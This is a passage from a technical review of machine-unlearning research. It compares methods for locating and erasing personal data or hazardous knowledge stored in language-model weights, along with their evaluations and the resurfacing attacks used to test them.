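Suresh and Hariharan point out that this guarantee holds only if the locating step found the right token and layer. Otherwise, the projection protects the wrong directions. The guarantee also covers only the sample of knowledge in $K_0$. When they made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the edits succeeded 99% of the time, as in the original work, but the score for leaving similar facts alone fell from 89% to 69%. Performance got worse after about 5,000 edits.

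In *LACUNA*, the questions about people to forget and people to remember have the same format, so their keys overlap. If a key to be edited lies entirely in directions that preserved keys use, $P$ maps it to zero and the edit can't change its value. Weakening the protection also exposes the preserved answers to the edit. Boglioni and colleagues found that stronger settings reduced recall of both groups almost equally.

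This failure is weak evidence about causal tracing, which AlphaEdit normally uses to choose layers, because Boglioni and colleagues didn't run it. They followed earlier advice to use early-to-middle layers and edited layers 4 to 8 in both models, although the 1B model has 16 layers and the 7B model has 32.

### What the models forgot and kept

These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

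| Method | Forget-set tokens still right | Retain-set tokens still right | Change on ARC-Easy, points | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | -6 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | -18 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | +2 | 0.915 |

The oracle forgot the most and kept everything it was supposed to keep. MemFlex's retention is worse than it looks because, although the correct tokens usually still ranked first, the probability of the retained answers fell to 1.7%, compared with nearly 100% for SimNPO and the oracle. The changes on ARC-Easy are all multiples of 2 points, which is consistent with a 50-question test, so only the larger differences mean much.

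SimNPO did more damage to the 7B model, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points depending on the field. The oracle changed the score by at most 1.5 points.

For phone numbers, however, SimNPO made the models forget more than the oracle did, even though the oracle was given the numbers' exact location. SimNPO left 1.7% of the tokens in the 1B model and 1.1% in the 7B model, compared with 6.3% and 11.0% for the oracle.

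### Trying to bring the details back

For the resurfacing attack, Boglioni and colleagues gave each unlearned model another round of instruction tuning. The new examples used memorized details of other people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had at least one detail leaked.

This tuning changes only the last two layers, where nobody had planted data, and its examples don't contain the forgotten details. If a detail comes back, either it survived in the earlier layers or the model guessed it. The attack is fairly weak, so a model that leaks nothing may still hold the data.

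For email addresses, models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked the least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases data instead of hiding it.

The other fields support this less well. For phone numbers and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite a precision close to chance. With MemFlex, whose precision was no better than chance, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues call this result an isolated exception and do not explain it.

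Incomplete forgetting could explain part of the email result. In the 1B model, the methods that leaked more had also left more of the email tokens in place before the attack, from 63.2% for AlphaEdit down to 1.6% for the oracle. SimNPO had left 17.7% of the email tokens but only 1.7% of the phone-number tokens, which may be why it matched the oracle on phone numbers. Incomplete forgetting can't explain all of it, since MemFlex and the oracle both left 1.6% of the email tokens in the 7B model but differed in how well they withstood the attack.

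Guessing may also explain some of the leaked email addresses. Boglioni and colleagues describe email addresses as more predictable than license numbers, and 200 attempts give a model many chances to construct an address from a name. Running the same attack on a model not trained on data about these people would show how many addresses it can guess, but the paper reports leaks only for the unlearned models.

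SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details, and in one comparison of license numbers the two sets of people were identical. These sets are small, but Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details are harder to forget, whichever weights a method changes.

### Why the two oracle experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues found that an oracle region did no better than a random one, but their experiment differs from *LACUNA* in several ways.

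| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set went | A random 10% of MLP value vectors | A random 15% of single weights, in attention as well as MLP layers |
| Where the retain set went | All weights, including the oracle region | A separate 15% of weights |
| How planting worked | Training on the forget set last, with all other weights frozen | Training on all groups and general text together |
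| Unlearning objective | The same in both regions, repeated for four objectives | Gradient difference for the oracle, other objectives for its rivals |
| What the oracle competes with | A random region of equal size | Three existing methods |
| Outcome | Tradeoff between forgetting and retaining | Forgetting, retention, general ability and leaks after an attack |

Lee and colleagues changed only the location, so their experiment is the better test of whether location affects the tradeoff. In *LACUNA*, the oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective, the number of weights it may change and its settings. On the 7B model, SimNPO's learning rate was twice the oracle's, and its forgetting term was weighted three times as heavily.

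Running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size would help distinguish between these explanations, but neither the main text nor the appendices report this control or gradient difference without a mask. We therefore can't conclude that the oracle did better because it changed the right weights. Limiting gradient difference to any 15% of the weights might have protected the model's general abilities just as well, and gradient difference might have been more robust than SimNPO on email addresses whichever weights it changed.

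Separating the retain set also gives the oracle an advantage it wouldn't have in a real model. The details of the people to remember are stored in other weights, so the oracle can't directly overwrite them. An ordinary model would be more like the one in Lee and colleagues' experiment. There, the oracle region had learned from the retain set like every other part of the model, so both regions carried the same risk of overwriting what it taught.

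The training in *LACUNA* is also more realistic because it mixes personal data with general text instead of adding it in a separate last step. But text about the people makes up 44% of the training tokens, a far larger share than a real person's phone number would.

Researchers could use the released models to make the missing comparison. They could run gradient difference with the oracle's settings on a random 15% of the weights, drawn from the 70% that never learned from the profiles. They would then need to repeat the attack on both models after equal amounts of forgetting. If they instead drew the random weights from everything outside the forget mask, about 18% of the selection would be weights that hold the retain set, and overwriting those weights could alone cause a loss of retained details.

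The two main findings could both be true if unlearning elsewhere only cancels the planted knowledge and leaves it easier to recover. That would fit MemFlex's leaks of email addresses from the 7B model. But nobody has yet attacked a model unlearned in a random region and one unlearned in the oracle region under otherwise equal conditions.

### Confining data to chosen weights from the start

Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that finding stored knowledge may not always be realistic and that ordinary models may spread it widely. They suggest that developers confine sensitive data to particular weights during training. Developers would then know where it is without an attribution score.

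*LACUNA*'s masks come from this approach, called gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They added neurons to a network, directed the gradients from unwanted text mainly to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They used this to remove what a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had learned from stories that mention forests or trees.

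When labels covered only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more than retraining on filtered data, because the filtered data still contained the unlabeled ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this by "absorption". Once the added neurons help predict text about forests, they also help with unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. With complete labels, removal by filtering best withstood retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the stories it should have kept.

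Cloud and colleagues then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage was not specific to biology. They repaired the model with a short round of training on web text, then retrained it on two biology examples. After this, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on biology text and 0.032 above it on web text.

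Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of damage in *Memorization Sinks*. When they restricted repeated stories to a separate set of neurons, the model's other neurons still came to depend on that set, because both groups were active whenever the model made a prediction. Removing the separate neurons then hurt general performance, and the model had learned language less well even before the removal.

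They also tested removal after ordinary training. In a model trained 128 times on each of 100 stories, switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients was much less effective at removing the stories than at removing random strings of tokens attached to stories in a second model. They attribute this to overlap between memorized natural text and the model's general language abilities. A phone number is more like the random strings, though the sentence around it is more like the stories.

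Their own method gives the model a pool of neurons called memorization sinks. Each text activates the same subset of this pool whenever it appears, while the neurons outside the pool are shared by all texts. Training on other texts keeps interfering with what the shared neurons memorize about one text but rarely disturbs that text's sinks, so its exact wording collects there. Because most sinks are off at any time, the shared neurons also learn to work without them.

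In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on new ones. General performance was no worse than after training on data without repeats. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could still extract the texts. The method also depends on recognizing each repeated text. It still isolated the texts when 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but did so poorly at 50%.

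In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) deal with the dependence between neurons differently. Text labeled as unwanted changes only the designated weights, as in *LACUNA*. On text labeled as safe, they set those weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model. After training, they set the designated weights to zero permanently.

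They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. At any level of general performance, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. The method took the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training compute (the paper gives both figures).

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by retraining the models on a mixture that was half biology. A model unlearned with RMU returned to its original level after 50 steps. Their model took 350, the same as one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model whose training data excluded only the articles labeled as biology took 325. Their method therefore has a large advantage over unlearning after training but only a small one over filtering.

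Missed labels did little harm in a smaller test, where they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model after removal performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in that comparison was still tiny by current standards.

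Training has millions of tokens to sort when the target is a language or a school subject, but an erasure request may concern a single ten-digit number. If thousands of people's details share one set of designated weights, deleting those weights removes everyone's details. Removing only one person's number would require something closer to memorization sinks, with neurons assigned to that person's data before training begins.

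## When the storage site is not the best place to intervene

Most developers who receive an erasure request already have a trained model, so they can no longer confine the data to chosen weights. Suppose an attribution score could identify exactly which weights hold the phone number. Qian and colleagues tested whether knowing where information is stored also shows which weights to change.

### Planting and removing facts in two ways

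They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, some through a LoRA module and some through the model's own weights, which they call the backbone. They then scored where the model stored each fact, without using any unlearning results. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.981. They then ran NPO on 36 facts, once through LoRA and once through the backbone, training about six million parameters each time. They rated each run by how much the model forgot, minus the damage to its other knowledge.

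Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The better update matched the storage site for only 17 facts (47%). Qian and colleagues conclude that accurate localization doesn't reliably identify the better intervention.

The 17 matches add almost no information beyond LoRA's 35 wins, though. The unrounded AUROC, 0.98148, equals 318/324, and 324 is 18 × 18, so Qian and colleagues apparently planted 18 facts each way. If LoRA wins for all but one fact, the storage site and the better update can match for only 17 or 19 facts, depending on which group contains the exception. Even perfect localization would have given this result. If they had planted 30 of the facts through LoRA, the match would have been 29 or 31 out of 36, and localization would have looked like a good guide to where to intervene.

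A more informative test is whether LoRA's lead, which averaged 0.19, depended on where the fact was stored. If storage location mattered, we'd expect a smaller lead for facts in the backbone. Qian and colleagues report a correlation of -0.23 between the localization score and the lead. Because the score separates backbone facts from the others almost perfectly, this correlation roughly compares the average lead in the two groups. With 36 facts, its 95% interval runs from about -0.52 to 0.11, so the result is consistent with either no effect of storage location or a moderate one.

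### Equal numbers of weights, unequal updates

LoRA may have won because it is a more capable kind of update. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two small trained matrices:

$$W' \;=\; W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. In Llama 3 8B, for example, each MLP layer has 14,336 value vectors of 4,096 numbers. A rank-8 update trains $8\times(4{,}096+14{,}336)=147{,}456$ numbers and can change every value vector in the layer, though only along eight directions. Training 36 whole value vectors would update just as many numbers but leave the other 14,300 vectors frozen. If the backbone update had consisted of whole value vectors, as in Qian and colleagues' other experiments, it would have missed many of the neurons that respond to a given prompt.

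Results from ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that two updates with the same number of trained parameters can differ in effectiveness. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA on the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than LoRA on the MLP layers with about the same number of trained parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was also about ten times the best rate for training all the weights. Qian and colleagues list the objective, batches, number of steps, seeds and approximate parameter count as matched, but not the learning rate. If they used one rate for both updates, it could have put the backbone update at a disadvantage.

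Training a model's most important weights can make it worse. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied "super weights", individual weights whose removal ruins a model. Zeroing a few of them multiplied the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model by more than 3,600. Because super weights are unusually large, the researchers ranked weights by size and trained only the largest 4,096 on four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to 26%. It rose to 64% when they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the MLP output matrices, where most of the large weights are. A low-rank update to those matrices reached 69%, but trained far more parameters. The researchers used the same learning rate throughout, so a lower rate might have prevented the drop in accuracy. They also studied learning a task, which may differ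 from forgetting a fact.

The controlled experiment therefore compares two kinds of update more than it compares two locations. Isolating the effect of location requires using the same kind of update in both places, as Lee and colleagues did with their oracle and random regions. They found no advantage for the oracle region, which is better evidence for Qian and colleagues' conclusion than the 17 out of 36 result.

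LoRA's success also does not show that the facts were erased. If the backbone still holds a fact, removing the LoRA module would bring it back. Qian and colleagues did not run a resurfacing attack and list stronger attacks as future work.

### Scoring the effect of the unlearning step

Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the unlearning step would do to the model. Their Intervention Score treats each value vector as one group of weights. Let $u$ be the direction of the first unlearning step, so that the step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta u$ for a small step size $\eta$. If only group $g$ moved, a loss $\ell_q$ would change by about $\eta$ times

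$$e_{g,q}\;=\;-\big\langle \nabla_g \ell_q,\; u_g\big\rangle$$

Here $\nabla_g\ell_q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the group's weights, $u_g$ is the part of the step inside the group, and the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The method computes this for the forget set ($F$), the retain set ($R$), other behavior to protect ($P$) and neutral text ($N$). The predicted damage $d_g$ is the larger of $e_{g,R}$ and $e_{g,P}$, or zero if both are negative. The score is then

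$$\text{score}(g)\;=\;\frac{e_{g,F}-d_g}{\epsilon+|e_{g,N}|}$$

A positive $e_{g,F}$ predicts forgetting, while positive values of $e_{g,R}$ and $e_{g,P}$ predict damage. The denominator lowers the score of groups that also affect unrelated text, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose value vector A has only two weights, the step in those weights is $u_g=(-3,-1)$, and the gradient of the forget-set loss is $(2,1)$. Then $e_{g,F}=-(2\times(-3)+1\times(-1))=7$. The table compares A with two other vectors and omits $\epsilon$.

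| Value vector | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |

B ranks above A because changing it does less harm for each unit of forgetting. C ranks first, even though changing it would cause almost no forgetting, because its effect on neutral text is even smaller. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 would lower C's score to 0.9 and put B first with a score of 5, so the ranking can depend on this constant.

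The score also predicts only the first of 200 steps. NPO's gradient is initially identical to gradient ascent's. With the same retain loss, the score would therefore rank the value vectors identically for NPO and gradient difference, although the two objectives behave very differently by the end.

SimNPO starts with a different gradient, and here changing the objective changed the selection considerably. On Natural-TOFU, the authors' dataset derived from TOFU, the groups selected for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143, which is the number of shared groups divided by the number that appear in at least one selection. Two selections of equal size with this overlap share a quarter of their groups. That is far above the 1% or less expected by chance, but the model stores a fact in the same place whichever objective a developer uses, so a pure storage score would have selected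 the same groups both times. Comparing two runs of the score on different samples of text would show how much of the difference is noise.

### Results on Natural-TOFU and *LACUNA*

The next table shows how much better or worse each selection did than random value vectors. "Storage" is a control that selects vectors by a storage score, and Projected Causal is a method based on causal interventions. The *LACUNA* column averages NPO and SimNPO, and its scores are on a different scale.

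| Selection | Natural-TOFU, NPO | Natural-TOFU, SimNPO | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Score | +0.003 | +0.002 | +1.12 |
| Storage | -0.028 | -0.155 | +0.59 |
| Projected Causal | -0.106 | -0.125 | +0.86 |
| MemFlex | -0.090 | -0.203 | +0.99 |

On Natural-TOFU, choosing vectors by storage was worse than choosing them at random. This is better evidence for Qian and colleagues' argument than their controlled experiment, because every selection on Natural-TOFU used the same kind of update. But choosing vectors by Intervention Score was barely better than choosing them at random.

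On *LACUNA*, storage can't explain why the scores beat random selection, and the best method also depended on the unlearning objective. Among ten existing methods and controls, Projected Causal ranked first under NPO but eighth under SimNPO.

Qian and colleagues' full method also revises its selection late in training. In direct comparisons on *LACUNA*, it beat three chosen rival methods by 0.43 to 0.85 under NPO and three by 0.50 to 0.57 under SimNPO. It won 8 to 12 of the 12 runs in each comparison, though 8 wins could easily be due to chance.

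The full method gave weaker results with gradient difference. Averaged over four kinds of personal data, it scored 102.6, behind five of eight alternatives. Projected Causal scored highest, at 109.7. Birth cities accounted for most of the gap, since all eight alternatives did better on them, by 5.9 to 28.5 points. After seeing this, Qian and colleagues also compared the methods without birth cities. Their method then led Projected Causal by 0.014 on average but lost five of nine runs. With new random seeds, it trailed by 0.86 and again lost five of nine. They conclude that which method ranks higher depends on the seed.

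Scores are around 100 under gradient difference and 1 to 7 under the other two objectives. Gradient difference can make an answer less likely without limit, so a method may gain points by lowering the probability of a birth city that the model has already forgotten. Differences of a few points may therefore matter little to the person whose birth city it is.

### Revising the selection during training

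A good initial selection of value vectors may become a poor one as unlearning changes the model. On Natural-TOFU, the full method checks for this after 160 of the 200 steps. From that point, it runs 20 more steps twice, once with the current vectors and once with the lowest-scoring 1% swapped for the best unselected ones. If the swap looks sufficiently better, the method tries swapping 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, runs each version to the end, and keeps the one with the best final score.

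Revision raised the final score by 0.002 to 0.008 under NPO and SimNPO. Under gradient difference, it raised a score of about 102 by 0.165, with six wins and six ties. Losses were impossible because the method picks the best finished run by the same score that measures success, and leaving the selection unchanged is always an option. The results suggest that small swaps near the end improve the score little, but they don't show whether a larger or earlier change would help.

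Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed locations through training more closely. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks while training them to keep answering science questions from OpenBookQA. At each step they looked for the task's circuit, a small set of weight matrices and connections that is enough to perform the task. They measured how far it had moved by

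$$\text{CD}\;=\;\sum_{i\to j}\big|\,I_{ij}^{\theta}-I_{ij}^{\theta'}\,\big|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of intervening on the connection from matrix $i$ to matrix $j$, before ($\theta$) and after ($\theta'$) training.

The circuits moved on every task, including tasks restricted to examples the model had answered perfectly from the start. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 3 to 7 points during training, so the model's behavior changed too. CD also adds up absolute differences, so random error in the estimates makes it positive even if nothing has moved. Circuits computed from different examples on the same model often differed noticeably, which suggests that this error isn't negligible. Measuring CD between two such circuits, with no training in between, would give a baseline.

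Circuits for factual questions moved least. On two sets of these questions, the MLP part of the circuit moved by 0.41 and 0.46 on the paper's CD scale, compared with 0.74 and 0.84 for reversing lists and continuing repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes localization look more useful in unlearning than it is in general, because a location found before training happens to remain roughly right. However, CD treats each weight matrix as a single unit, so a phone number could move between neurons of one MLP without changing CD.

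They then compared unlearning in the circuit's components with unlearning in the same number of random components. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the unwanted task, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components that could change | Hazardous biology, forgetting | Hazardous biology, retention | Repeated patterns, forgetting | Repeated patterns, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
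| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit beat random components by about two points on both measures for biology, and by less than one point for repeated patterns. That fits the explanation, but the biology questions have four options, so guessing alone gives a forgetting score of 0.75, and all three versions were already close to that. A two-point advantage is also small, and Lee and colleagues found no advantage for scored value vectors.

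Chen and colleagues tested whether it helps to train the circuit a model has after fine-tuning instead of the one it has before. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the resulting circuit, then returned to the original weights and trained only that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA compared with training the original circuit. Because the method requires fine-tuning the whole model first, they present the result as a reason to look for ways to predict that circuit.

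In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn the mask during unlearning, so they don't need a separate search. Weights with little effect on the objective change slightly at first and then freeze, while those with more effect keep training. They build the mask from evidence accumulated over many steps so that one unusual batch doesn't determine it.

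### A different layer for each token

TULIP varies the location by input rather than by stage of training. Kim and colleagues' transplant experiment also avoids a weakness of causal tracing. In tracing, the later layers belong to a model that has learned the fact, so they may supply part of it themselves. Kim and colleagues transplanted one model's internal state into a second model that had not been trained on the forget set, and the second model produced the answer. Its later layers couldn't have supplied any of the fact, so the answer had to be in the transplanted state.

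A developer doesn't have a model trained without the forget set, so TULIP estimates the layer where the answer is ready with the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see which token it already favors. For a context $x$ and an unwanted next token $t$, the chosen layer is

$$\hat\ell(x)\;=\;\min\{\ell:\ \hat t_k(x)=t\ \text{ for all } k\ge \ell\}$$

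where $\hat t_k(x)$ is the top token at layer $k$. In other words, it is the first layer from which $t$ stays on top until the end. Each digit of a phone number can therefore get its own layer. TULIP then trains the state at that layer to be at right angles to the vector $w_t$ that the output step uses for the token:

$$\ell_f\;=\;\cos^2\!\big(\phi(h_{\hat\ell(x)}),\,w_t\big)$$

Here $h_{\hat\ell(x)}$ is the state and $\phi$ is the model's final normalization. The gradient reaches every layer up to $\hat\ell(x)$ and none after it. A second loss keeps the states for retain-set text close to their original values at every layer. So TULIP locates a point in the computation, and training determines which earlier weights change, without identifying the ones that store the number.

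Kim and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 5% of TOFU as the forget set. The table gives forget quality as a plain p-value, where 1 means no detected difference from a retrained model. LUNAR moves internal states toward those that produce a refusal. The last two columns show forget quality after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which can undo small changes and bring back forgotten answers.

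| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Reworded questions | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

When Kim and colleagues asked for the name of an invented geology author from Karachi, the model unlearned with TULIP gave the same wrong name as the retrained model, while the models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO still gave the right one. TULIP did not always do best. With 10% of TOFU and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.16 and LUNAR scored 0.37. On hazardous biology questions, TULIP lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 37%, which was further than any competing method but still above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on general knowledge fell from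 59% to 53%.

Some of the benefit comes from the layer and some from the loss. Applying NPO's loss at TULIP's layers raised NPO's forget quality from 0.39 to 0.55 and its utility from 0.86 to 0.95, while RMU's forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39. TULIP's own loss scored nearly 1.00 at the same layers. Each figure comes from a single run, and NPO's forget quality varied widely between runs, so its gain in utility is more reliable than its gain in forget quality. Stopping the gradient at an intermediate layer also leaves fewer weights to update, which could protect utility by itself.

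With 4-bit weights, TULIP's forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30, below the scores of both RMU and LUNAR. Kim and colleagues suspect that its change along a single direction is too localized to survive coarse rounding. They didn't try to retrain the model on the forgotten answers, so it isn't clear whether TULIP removed them from the early layers or only kept them from forming on the prompts they tested.
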